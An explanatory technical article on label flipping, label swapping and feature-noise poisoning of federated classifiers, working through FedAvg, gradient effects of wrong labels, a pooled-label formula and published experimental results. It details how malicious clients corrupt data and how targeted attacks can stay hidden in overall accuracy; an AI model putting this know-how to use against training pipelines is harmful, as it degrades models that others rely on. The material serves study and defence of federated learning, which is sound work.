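# Label flipping, label swapping and feature noise as poisoning attacks on federated classifiers

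## How does federated training work, and what can a bad client change?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which merges them into a shared, or global, model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method's name and its standard algorithm. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

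Federated training is designed to keep raw data on the client, so the server cannot inspect the examples or labels a client trained on. A client may have wrong labels by accident, but deliberately training on corrupted data to damage the shared model is called data poisoning. In its simplest forms, which require no expertise, the client corrupts its examples, their labels, or both.

### One round of federated averaging

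Training runs in rounds, often hundreds of them. In federated averaging (FedAvg), a round has four steps.

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the error on them, makes the change and moves on to the next batch.
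3. Each client uploads its new parameters. Some systems have it upload the difference from the model it received instead; that difference is the client's update.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to the size of its dataset.

Write $w_t$ for the parameters of the global model after round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of chosen clients, $n_k$ for the number of examples client $k$ holds and $w_{t+1}^k$ for the model it sends back. The server then computes

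$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k.$$

Adding the weighted average of the updates to the old model gives the same result. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes both versions. In a small example, three clients have unequal datasets, and the single parameter we follow is 1.0 when the round begins.

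| Client | Examples | Weight | Parameter after local training | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.06 |

The last column adds up to +0.05, so the new global value is 1.05. The server does the same for every parameter. Even the smaller of McMahan and colleagues' two digit-recognition networks has 199,210 parameters.

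McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two neural networks fails badly when they start from different random parameters. When both start from the same parameters, the average can do better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg starts every client from the same global model in each round. This includes any malicious client, so its training combines with the others' as well as an honest client's does.

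The example also shows that the number of malicious clients can be a misleading measure of their influence. One malicious client out of three carries 60% of the weight if it is C, but 10% if it is A. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), a much-used reference for the attacks below, instead uses a plain average, in which A, B and C would count equally. In its experiments, the server also picks only 5 of 50 clients per round, so with 5 malicious clients among the 50, about 58% of rounds would include none of them.

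### The classifier and its loss

A classifier takes the features of an input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a probability for each possible class. A convenient example is Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing, small and grey, in ten classes numbered 0 to 9. The last layer of the network produces one score $z_c$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

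$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives an image of a shirt scores of 2 for "shirt", 1 for "T-shirt" and 0 for "coat". If we ignore the other seven classes, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The error in the model's prediction is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the labelled class $y$. With the label "shirt", the loss here is 0.41. Changing the label to "coat", with the same image and model, raises the loss to 2.41. Gradient descent reduces the loss whatever the label, so training on the relabelled example pushes the model towards answering "coat".

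### IID and non-IID data

Much of the theory of distributed training assumes that client data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each client's examples look like a random sample of the whole. Data on phones are not IID, because they reflect each user's habits. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) divides the differences between clients into skew in the labels, the features (people in cities and in the country photograph different things) and the quantity of data.

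Most benchmark datasets come undivided, so researchers have to split them among simulated clients (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*). McMahan and colleagues split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in two ways. For the IID version, they shuffled the images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had only two digits. With one set of training settings, the network reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds on the IID split and after 229 rounds on the non-IID split.

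That split doesn't allow for degrees of imbalance. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, made the imbalance adjustable with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of proportions that add up to one. For each client they draw a list, $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall mix of classes, and fill the client's dataset in those proportions. When $\alpha$ is very large, every client gets the overall mix. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class. They tried eight values of $\alpha$ on 100 clients with 500 images each, and accuracy changed most at low $\alpha$, where clients come close to holding one class.

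The Dirichlet split is now routine, often with $\alpha = 0.5$, which *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats as severe skew. Implementations of the split vary. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) draws, for each class, the proportion of examples that goes to each client, so clients differ in dataset size as well as class mix. Because FedAvg weights clients by dataset size, this also changes how much weight a malicious client has.

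Under a skewed split, the damage from relabelling depends on which clients turn malicious, because a client that holds no shirts has no shirts to relabel. The Dirichlet split changes only how common each class is at a client, so every client still labels a shirt as a shirt unless it corrupts its labels.

### What the malicious client can and cannot do

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what the attacker knows. Tolpegin and colleagues give one that fits these attacks. A malicious client can alter the training data on its own device, but it cannot see or change anyone else's data. It does not change the training software, the loss function or the server's averaging. It trains as the protocol requires and uploads the result. The server is honest. The attacker gains control of such clients by adding devices, breaking into existing ones or paying their owners.

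Accounts differ on how much the attacker knows about the model. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, say a malicious client can see the whole global model, since the server sends it a copy. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the attacker cannot see it, because someone who only tampers with the data on a phone has no access to the training program. The simple attacks require no knowledge of the model, and the attacker can corrupt the data once, before training starts. Shejwalkar and colleagues regard this blind, one-time data poisoning as one of only two threat models of practical value for deployed systems.

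The other is model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the update itself. In the example above, client A's update of +0.2 moved the global parameter by 0.02. A model poisoner in A's place could multiply the update by ten before sending it and move the parameter by the full 0.2. A data poisoner can't scale the update this way, because it has to come from real training on some dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the limit with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of data can make that gradient 50, but a model poisoner can upload 50 directly. Noise can also be added to either the data or the update. In the "Gaussian random attack", the client uploads random numbers as its update, which is model poisoning and has little to do with noisy images.

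In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, appears in the input. The model classifies ordinary images as usual. An attacker can do this purely by poisoning data, as in the classic version, BadNets, which stamps the trigger on some training images and gives them the target label. But the attacker must also get the trigger into the input at test time. The attacks considered here don't require this, because they make the model err on clean images that honest users supply.

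Attackers also differ in their aims. A targeted attack raises the errors on particular classes without affecting the others, so overall performance looks normal. An untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy, and Wei and colleagues call its extreme form denial of service. A mild untargeted attack can go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a provider whose model reaches about 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%. Without a reliable benchmark for its own application, the provider cannot tell how much accuracy it lost.

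### Four ways to corrupt an example

Take one Fashion-MNIST image of a shirt, correctly labelled "shirt", in the hands of a malicious client.

| Strategy | What the client does | The image afterwards | The label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | Draws a wrong label at random for each example | Unchanged | Any of the other nine, say "bag" |
| Relabelling or swapping chosen classes | Gives every shirt the label of one target class; in a swap, also gives every image of that class the label "shirt" | Unchanged | "T-shirt", as for every other shirt |
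| Feature noise | Adds random values to the pixels | Grainy | Still "shirt" |
| Combined noise | Adds random values to the pixels and draws a random wrong label | Grainy | Any of the other nine |

The second row is targeted. The other three are normally untargeted, since the client treats all classes alike.

The term "label flipping" covers at least three operations. *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (2021) uses it for random wrong labels. Tolpegin and colleagues and *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) use it for one-way relabelling, in which every example of a source class gets the label of a target class. The third meaning is label permutation, where one fixed rule changes every label. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) replaces label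 $y$ by $9 - y$, which amounts to five label swaps at once. On Fashion-MNIST, this rule would turn every shirt (6) into a dress (3) and every dress into a shirt. *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023) uses an arbitrary table in which 0 becomes 3, 3 becomes 5 and 5 becomes 0, so no two classes swap labels.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, lists random, inverse and targeted versions of label flipping but runs only the targeted one. *GShield* (2025) also counts as label flipping a "clean-label" variant that adds noise to the data and leaves the labels correct. Two results for "label flipping" may therefore describe different attacks, so readers need to check what each attack changes before comparing the numbers.

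### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of all test examples that the global model classifies correctly, and it is a good measure of an untargeted attack's effect. For a targeted attack, source-class recall is more informative. It is the share of test examples from the attacked class that the model still classifies correctly. If the test set has 1,000 shirts and the model recognises 800, recall for shirts is 80%.

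The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of source-class test examples that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. It can be well above zero without an attack. Tolpegin and colleagues' unpoisoned Fashion-MNIST model classified 118 of the 1,000 test shirts as T-shirts, an ASR of 11.8%, so only the increase above that level can be attributed to the attacker. Recall and ASR need not add up to 100%, because the model classifies some shirts as coats or pullovers. In backdoor studies, ASR usually means the success rate on images that carry the trigger instead.

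A targeted attack can be almost invisible in a model's accuracy. If the test set has ten classes of equal size, accuracy is the average of the ten recalls. Suppose each recall is 85%, and an attack reduces the recall for shirts to zero without affecting the other classes. Accuracy falls from 85% to 9 × 85 / 10 = 76.5%, a loss of 8.5 points. Even if the model had been perfect, the loss would have been only ten points unless the attack also affected other classes. Ruining two classes can lower accuracy by twenty points. With a hundred equal classes, losing one lowers accuracy by at most one point, which most operators would put down to chance.

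The attack success rate (ASR) changes in larger steps than overall accuracy because it is computed on fewer images. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), where the attack relabels images of circles as donuts, the ASR covers 500 circle images. A changed prediction on one of them can move the ASR by 0.2 points but overall accuracy by only 0.02 points.

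## What does a wrong label do to a client's update?

A data poisoner runs the ordinary training software, so a wrong label can reach the global model only through the gradient, the list of slopes that gradient descent uses to change the parameters. In the network's last layer, the label enters the gradient through a single subtraction.

### The gradient in the final layer

The earlier layers of an image classifier, called the backbone, turn the image into a list of numbers, the embedding $h$. The final layer, called the head, computes a vector of class scores $z = Wh + b$, where the weight matrix $W$ has one row per class and $b$ has one constant per class. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities $p$.

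For an image with label $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Now differentiate with respect to the score of one class, $z_c$. The first term gives −1 if $c$ is the labelled class and 0 if it is not. The second gives $e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_c$. If $e_y$ is the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere, the slopes for all the scores together are $p - e_y$. This vector is the error. Each score depends on its row of $W$ through the embedding, so the chain rule gives

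$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p - e_y)\,h^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p - e_y.$$

Row $c$ of the weight gradient is the embedding times the error for class $c$. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a negative error adds some of the embedding to that class's weights, which raises the class's score for similar images. A positive error lowers the score.

Suppose a three-class model gives a picture of a shirt probabilities of 0.7 for "shirt", 0.2 for "T-shirt" and 0.1 for "coat". With the correct label, the error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If a malicious client relabels the picture "T-shirt", the error becomes (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and its length grows from 0.37 to 1.07. The embedding doesn't change, so the final layer's weight gradient also becomes nearly three times as large.

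The difference between the two errors is (1, −1, 0), and it would be the same for any prediction. Relabelling therefore adds a fixed term to the honest gradient, while the honest gradient itself shrinks as the model improves. A wrong label has the greatest relative effect on a model that is already good:

| Model's prediction (shirt, T-shirt, coat) | Length of error, correct label | Length of error, label "T-shirt" | Ratio |
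|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.37 | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 1.39 | 57 |

The last column can grow without limit, but the length of the wrong-label error never exceeds √2, about 1.41, which it approaches as the model becomes certain of the true class. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar bound for softmax regression, a classifier with only a final layer, where no choice of label can make an example's gradient longer than twice the length of its feature vector.

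This proof does not cover a full network, because the embeddings can grow during training. Peng and colleagues have only measurements for that case. They trained small networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that the distance between the poisoned client's gradient and the honest average stayed bounded throughout. When each client held a single class, the poisoned gradient was about as far from the average as the most distant honest one.

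### Where the wrong label shows in the update

In the example, relabelling changed the rows for "shirt" and "T-shirt" but not the row for "coat". *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* builds on this pattern. Honest and malicious clients disagree only about the source class, so the errors for the source and target classes stay large while the errors for the other classes shrink as training goes on. The effect is harder to see in a big network, because those two rows are a tiny part of the update. With ten classes and 1,280-number embeddings, the two rows and their constants make up 2,562 of the head's 12,810 parameters. Those 2,562 parameters are about a quarter of one percent of a network with 970,762 parameters.

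Unless the client trains only the head, the error also backpropagates into the backbone as $W^\top(p - e_y)$, so a wrong label also affects how the model represents the image.

A server can sometimes work out a client's labels from its update. For each example, only the labelled class has a negative error, so after one plain gradient step on a batch, a class's entry in the gradient for $b$ can be negative only if some example in the batch has that label. *Federated Art Chase* tested this with a simulated server and a client's single step on five sketches. Picking the most negative entries recovered four of the five labels. Searching all possible sets of labels recovered all five, but only within a narrow range of one tuning weight.

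Recovering the labels from a client's update doesn't expose the attacker, because the server recovers the labels the client trained on, whether or not they are correct. If a client has relabelled all its circles as donuts, its update contains evidence of donuts and none of circles. An honest client that holds no circles sends the same evidence.

### Nine honest clients and one that relabels

In this example, ten clients have the same number of shirts. Nine label them correctly, and the tenth labels every shirt "T-shirt". To keep the sums simple, we assume that the network gives all the shirts the same probabilities and that each client takes one gradient step per round.

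| Prediction (shirt, T-shirt, coat) | Error at each honest client | Error at the malicious client | Average over the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.70, −0.80, 0.10) | (−0.20, 0.10, 0.10) |
| (0.90, 0.10, 0.00) | (−0.10, 0.10, 0.00) | (0.90, −0.90, 0.00) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | (−0.05, 0.04, 0.01) | (0.95, −0.96, 0.01) | (0.05, −0.06, 0.01) |

When the model gives "shirt" a probability of 0.70, the average error for that class is negative, so training raises the model's confidence in the right answer despite the attack. At 0.95 the average error is positive, and training lowers the score. The probability settles near 0.9, where the malicious client's gradient is nine times as long as each honest client's and points the opposite way. The attack lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change its predictions, because "shirt" still has the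 highest probability.

Peng and colleagues derive a general version of this balance for plain averaging. They measure failure by the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient, which would be zero if the model fitted the honest data as well as it could. Part of this squared length remains however long training lasts, and they show that this part is at most on the order of $m^2A^2$. Here $m$ is the share of clients that are malicious and $A$ is the greatest distance between a malicious client's gradient and the honest average.

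In the example, $m$ is 0.1. The two errors at the balance point differ by (1, −1, 0), so $A$ is √2 if we leave out the embedding, and $m^2A^2$ is 0.02. The honest error at that point is (−0.1, 0.1, 0), whose squared length is also 0.02. The formula limits how far the model moves from the honest optimum, but it does not give the number of images the model gets wrong, which is zero here.

### The pooled label mix

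The same reasoning works for any mixture of labels. Among all the training examples that look like $x$, let $q(c|x)$ be the share that carries the label $c$. The average error over those examples is

$$\sum_c q(c|x)\,(p - e_c) = p - q,$$

and it vanishes only when the prediction equals the mixture. A model trained with cross-entropy thus learns the proportions of the labels in its training data, whether or not the labels are right.

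To find the mixture under attack, take $\beta$ as the poisoned data share and $T(y,c)$ as the probability that the attacker turns label $y$ into label $c$. Then

$$q(c|x) = \sum_y p(y|x)\Big[(1-\beta)\cdot \mathbf{1}(c=y) + \beta \cdot T(y,c)\Big].$$

$p(y|x)$ is the true probability that an image like $x$ belongs to class $y$, not the model's output, and $\mathbf{1}(c=y)$ is 1 when $c$ equals $y$ and 0 otherwise. The first term in the square brackets covers the examples that keep their label, and the second covers those the attacker relabels. If malicious clients hold more of one class than another, each class needs its own $\beta$.

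For a clear picture of a shirt, with a tenth of the shirts relabelled "T-shirt", the formula gives 0.9 and 0.1, as in the ten-client example. If an image is truly a shirt with probability 0.6 and a T-shirt with probability 0.4, relabelling 30% of the shirts gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for "shirt" and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 for "T-shirt", so the model's answer changes. For a clear shirt under the same attack, "shirt" still leads by 0.7 to 0.3. A partial attack should therefore change the model's answers on ambiguous images first.

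The formula comes from research on mislabelled data in centralised training. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) put the probability of each label turning into each other label in a matrix, and noted that a network trained without correction learns to predict the noisy labels. In the federated version, the matrix is $(1-\beta)I + \beta T$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

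Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that the top answer stays correct exactly when, within every class, the right label is more common than any single wrong one. This assumes that every image has one unmistakable class. Relabelling one class as another breaks the condition once half of the source class is relabelled, whereas random flips among ten classes break it only once nine-tenths of the labels are flipped. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) also derives the nine-tenths limit.

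In a federation, the effect of wrong labels depends on the share of the class's examples that carry them, not on the attacker's share of the clients or of the aggregation weight. Suppose a malicious client has 300 circles among its 1,500 sketches. The circles have a combined weight of 300/1,500 in its average gradient. The server multiplies that gradient by 1,500/$n$, where $n$ is the total number of sketches at all the clients, so the client's size cancels and the circles' weight becomes 300/$n$. This is exact if every client takes one plain gradient step per round.

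### What the formula assumes

The formula describes the model after it has converged, and it assumes that every client takes part in every round. If the server samples clients, as in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, $\beta$ changes from round to round, and a round with no malicious client moves the model back towards the correct label.

Patrini and colleagues state that there must also be enough data and that the model must be flexible enough to match the mixture for each kind of image. They cite an older result showing that even mild random label noise can leave models too simple to do this, typically linear ones, little better than guessing.

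Too much flexibility causes a different problem, since a large network can memorise individual wrong labels instead of learning the proportions. Zhu and colleagues found that a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, lost accuracy steadily on CIFAR images as they corrupted more labels, while the accuracy of linear classifiers on frozen, pretrained features barely changed. A linear head can therefore do well under label noise if the features beneath it are good.

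Clients usually take many steps before the server averages their models, and each drifts towards the best model for its own data. The averaged model can then settle somewhere other than the optimum for the pooled data. With plain gradient descent, a smaller learning rate reduces this gap.

### A test with ten clients and circles relabelled as donuts

The label-flipping runs in *Federated Art Chase*, a tutorial written for a summer school in Paris in October 2026, come close to these conditions. The task is to classify sketches from Quick, Draw!, a public collection of drawings from an online game, into ten classes that include circles and donuts. The organisers first trained a small pretrained image network centrally on 40,000 sketches, to 97.5% accuracy. They then froze the backbone and had ten clients train only the head, with all ten taking part in each of 50 rounds.

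Each client held between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches from seven to ten classes, in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.35$. Malicious clients labelled every circle in their training data "donut". The organisers chose the malicious clients separately for each run, so the five in one run did not include all three from another. By chance, the five held far fewer circles than the three.

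| Malicious clients | Share of FedAvg weight | Share of circles relabelled | ASR after 50 rounds | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

The run with five malicious clients is the best evidence for the formula. These clients had half the weight in the average but only 296 of the 1,381 circles. For this run, the formula gives a clear circle a probability of 0.79 for "circle", so the model should still classify it correctly. The model mistook 3 of the 500 test circles for donuts, the same number as without an attack. The attack could have changed the answer for images that were already close calls, but the ASR showed no such effect on the test circles.

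When all ten clients relabelled their circles, the attack success rate passed 50% in round 6 and 80% in round 7. Misclassifying 97.8% of one of ten classes should lower accuracy by 9.8 points, and it fell by 9.7.

With 64.3% of the circles relabelled, however, the formula fails. It gives "donut" a probability of 0.64 for a clear circle, so nearly every test circle should have become a donut. Only 63 of 500 did. (With FLTrust, a defence in which the server compares each update with one it computes on clean data, the ASR in this run was 0.8%.)

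### Why did 64.3% do so little?

Stopping training too early is a weak explanation for the low ASR on its own, unless the attack speeds up in later rounds. The ASR was still rising, from 11.8% after round 40 to 12.6% after round 50, but that is four more images in ten rounds. At that pace, the attack would need about 470 more rounds to reach half the circles. Six rounds were enough when every circle carried the wrong label.

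The narrow margin at the balance point probably matters more. With a mixture of 0.643 to 0.357, the score for "donut" is ahead by only ln(0.643/0.357), or about 0.59. A model that is 99% sure of "circle" starts with "circle" ahead by about 4.6. Training has to erase that lead and then stops just past the boundary, so a small shift in the balance point can leave most circles on the correct side. When all the circles are relabelled, there is no balance point, and training keeps raising the score for "donut" until even the images that are hardest to flip are classified as donuts.

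The clients' optimiser could produce such a shift. They trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, and they restarted it in every round. In *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) analysed adaptive optimisers restarted this way and showed that when clients' data differ, the model can converge to a point away from the pooled optimum. Lowering the learning rate closes this gap for plain gradient descent but not for these optimisers. Two later papers on AdamW, a close relative of Adam, *FedAdamW* (2025) and *DP-FedAdamW* (2026), also treat client drift as a problem to correct, although the second studies training with added privacy noise.

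In this experiment, the drift could have favoured the honest clients. The three malicious clients held 888 circles, about 300 each, and the seven honest clients held 493, about 70 each. Under plain gradient descent, the extra circles would give the malicious clients a proportionally larger push on the circle and donut rows. Adam removes part of that advantage because it rescales small and large gradients to produce steps of similar size. Each client's influence would then be closer to its weight in the average, and the honest clients together had 65.7% of that weight. This is a conjecture. Repeating the attack with plain gradient descent would test it, but the organisers did not do that.

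The choice of circles may also have protected the model. For each class, the organisers gave the clients the sketches on which the centrally trained model had the highest loss, so the attackers relabelled unusual circles, while the ASR was measured on ordinary ones. The formula applies to images like those in the training data, and a head could learn to classify the unusual circles as donuts and still recognise most ordinary ones.

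The model may have classified some of the odd circles as donuts from the start. In the tutorial's separate privacy test, it confidently classified the hardest of 128 circle sketches as a donut. Labelling such a sketch "donut" produces almost no gradient because the label agrees with the prediction. The organisers also suggest that the test circles may have been harder to flip because 403 of the 500 had been part of the central training data. Neither effect can fully prevent flipping, because the predictions for the same test circles changed within a few rounds when every client relabelled.

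The organisers ran each configuration once and tested no share of relabelled circles between 21.4% and 64.3% or between 64.3% and 100%. Their results support the claim that relabelling a large minority of circles does little harm to a pretrained model, but they do not show at what share the model stops recognising circles.

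## How much harm does random label flipping do?

Random label flipping affects every class, unlike the circles-and-donuts attack, so its damage shows in overall accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from research on "noisy labels", in which researchers corrupt labels at random to imitate careless annotators. This procedure is nearly the same as the attack, but studies define it differently, which affects their results.

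### Ways to choose the wrong label

Suppose a client flips a share $\eta$ (the flip rate) of its labels in a task with $C$ classes. The variants differ in how the client chooses the new labels.

| Variant | New label | Share of flipped examples whose label stays correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the wrong classes | Any of the other $C-1$ classes, with equal chance | 0 |
| Uniform over all classes | Any of the $C$ classes, with equal chance | $1/C$ |
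| Fixed permutation | One rule for all examples, such as $y$ to $9-y$ or $y$ to $y+1$ | 0 |
| Dynamic flipping | The class that the current global model finds least likely for that example | Almost 0 |

*OCT-FedSIR* (Gholami, Ali et al., 2026) uses the first definition for medical scans. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li et al., 2025), a benchmark of federated learning with noisy labels, uses the second. With ten classes, a nominal flip rate of 80% under the second definition makes only 72% of the labels wrong.

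A client can also flip the labels on only part of its data. One attack in *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives random wrong labels to half of each malicious client's examples. That paper runs seven kinds of attack at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the flipping.

Unlike the five swaps of $9-y$, the rule $y+1$ moves every class one place round a ring, with 9 becoming 0.

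Dynamic flipping requires access to the global model, so an attacker who can only tamper with stored data cannot use it. For a given prediction $p$, the squared length of the error with label $c$ is $\|p\|^2 + 1 - 2p_c$, so the least likely class gives the longest error. For the shirt with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the error has length 1.16 with the label "coat" and 1.07 with "T-shirt".

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) uses "dynamic" in a different sense, for attackers that behave honestly in some rounds and maliciously in others.

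### When do the wrong labels outvote the right one?

If all clients hold similar data, the share of poisoned data is $\beta = m\eta$, where $m$ is the share of malicious clients and $\eta$ is their flip rate. For example, $\beta = 0.2$ if 4 of 20 clients flip all their labels, or if all 20 flip a fifth of theirs.

In the pooled-label formula, when wrong labels are chosen uniformly, the right class of a clear image gets a share of $1-\beta$ and each wrong class gets $\beta/(C-1)$. These shares are equal when $\beta = (C-1)/C$, so the limit is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.75 for four. A permutation has the same limit as one-way relabelling, $\beta = 0.5$, for any number of classes. With two classes the attacks are identical because there is only one wrong label to choose.

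The table compares them for a clear image and ten classes. The lead is the right class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes after training has converged.

| Poisoned share $\beta$ | Random: right label, each wrong label | Lead | Permutation: right label, wrong label | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80, 0.02 | 3.6 | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.60, 0.04 | 2.6 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.4 |
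| 0.6 | 0.40, 0.07 | 1.8 | 0.40, 0.60 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.20, 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.20, 0.80 | −1.4 |

Ambiguous images do not weaken the limit for random flipping. If an image belongs to class $c$ with probability $p(c)$, the pooled share of label $c$ is

$$q(c) = \left(1 - \tfrac{10}{9}\beta\right)p(c) + \tfrac{\beta}{9}.$$

Random label flipping keeps the classes in the same order for every image when $\beta < 0.9$, so in theory it changes none of the classifier's answers until nine-tenths of the labels are wrong.

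A ring permutation can change the most likely label of an ambiguous image at a much smaller $\beta$. Take a Fashion-MNIST image that is a dress (class 3) with probability 0.6 and a coat (class 4) with probability 0.4. The rule $y+1$ relabels dresses as coats and coats as sandals. The share for "dress" falls to $0.6(1-\beta)$, while the share for "coat" becomes $0.4(1-\beta) + 0.6\beta$. The two shares are equal at $\beta = 0.25$.

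For dynamic flipping, the limit should depend on how often the attacker chooses new labels. If the attacker chooses them every round, training raises the probability of the targeted class until another class becomes the least likely. The wrong labels then spread over all the wrong classes, and the limit approaches 0.9. If the attacker chooses them only once, most images of a class probably get the same wrong label, and the limit is nearer 0.5. Both limits are predictions from the formula, and none of the experiments below used dynamic flipping.

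### Random flips at a few clients

In one setting, *FedSIR* (2026) splits an image benchmark among ten clients at $\alpha = 0.3$ and has three of them flip labels at random. FedAvg reached 60.7% accuracy with ten clean clients, 57.4% when the three noisy clients flipped 30% of their labels, and 53.1% when they flipped 90%. If the clients held equal amounts of data, $\beta$ was 0.09 at the 30% flipping rate and 0.27 at the 90% rate, both far below the limit.

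In the same setting, leaving the three noisy clients out of training gave 56.7%. Losing these clients' useful data therefore lowered the result by about four points, and at the 90% flip rate their wrong labels lowered it by about four more. At the 30% rate, keeping the noisy clients was no worse than leaving them out.

In an older experiment, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues measured a much larger drop in FedAvg's accuracy on handwritten digits, from 96.5% to 15.9%, when one of 30 clients flipped labels at random. But they combined the flipping with model replacement, a form of model poisoning that scales up the client's update, so the result is weak evidence of how much harm wrong labels do alone.

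Gholami and colleagues tested much higher noise levels, with 60% to 90% of clients noisy. Their largest dataset holds retinal scans in four classes (three diseases and healthy eyes), split among 30 clients that all took part in 100 rounds. FedAvg reached 99.0% with clean labels and averaged 70.1% across flip rates from 30% to 90% and three degrees of skew.

At the 90% rate and the mildest skew, its accuracy was 20.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With 60% to 90% of clients noisy, $\beta$ lies between 0.54 and 0.81, and the limit for four classes is 0.75. A result below guessing fits the formula only if the share of noisy clients was near 90%.

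### A permutation at a few clients

Karakulev and colleagues applied the $y+1$ rule to every label at 4 or 8 of 20 clients. The clients trained whole networks for ten epochs (passes through their own data) per round. The ranges below cover two Dirichlet splits, with $\alpha$ of 0.5 and 1. The last column shows accuracy when the server takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter, which is a fair guide to accuracy without an attack.

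| Dataset | FedAvg, 4 of 20 malicious | FedAvg, 8 of 20 malicious | Median, 4 of 20 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82–85% | 36–42% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 65–70% | 29–31% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40–41% | 10–11% | 91% |

These results violate the formula most clearly. With four malicious clients, CIFAR-10 accuracy falls by half, although the right label outnumbers the wrong one by four to one. With eight, accuracy drops to chance, although the right label still has a majority. Karakulev and colleagues describe the effect of label flipping on accuracy as minimal, which is true of the robust rules they tested but not of FedAvg.

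Intermittent attacks did less damage. With up to nine of the 20 clients attacking in only some rounds, FedAvg kept 25% to 26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% to 11% when eight attacked in every round.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 1$, and in one setting they relabelled examples of each class as one other class. But they spread the wrong labels over 100 clients, whose flip rates rose in even steps from 0 to 40%. The average flip rate was 20%, so $\beta$ was about the same as with Karakulev and colleagues' four attackers. FedAvg's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.8%.

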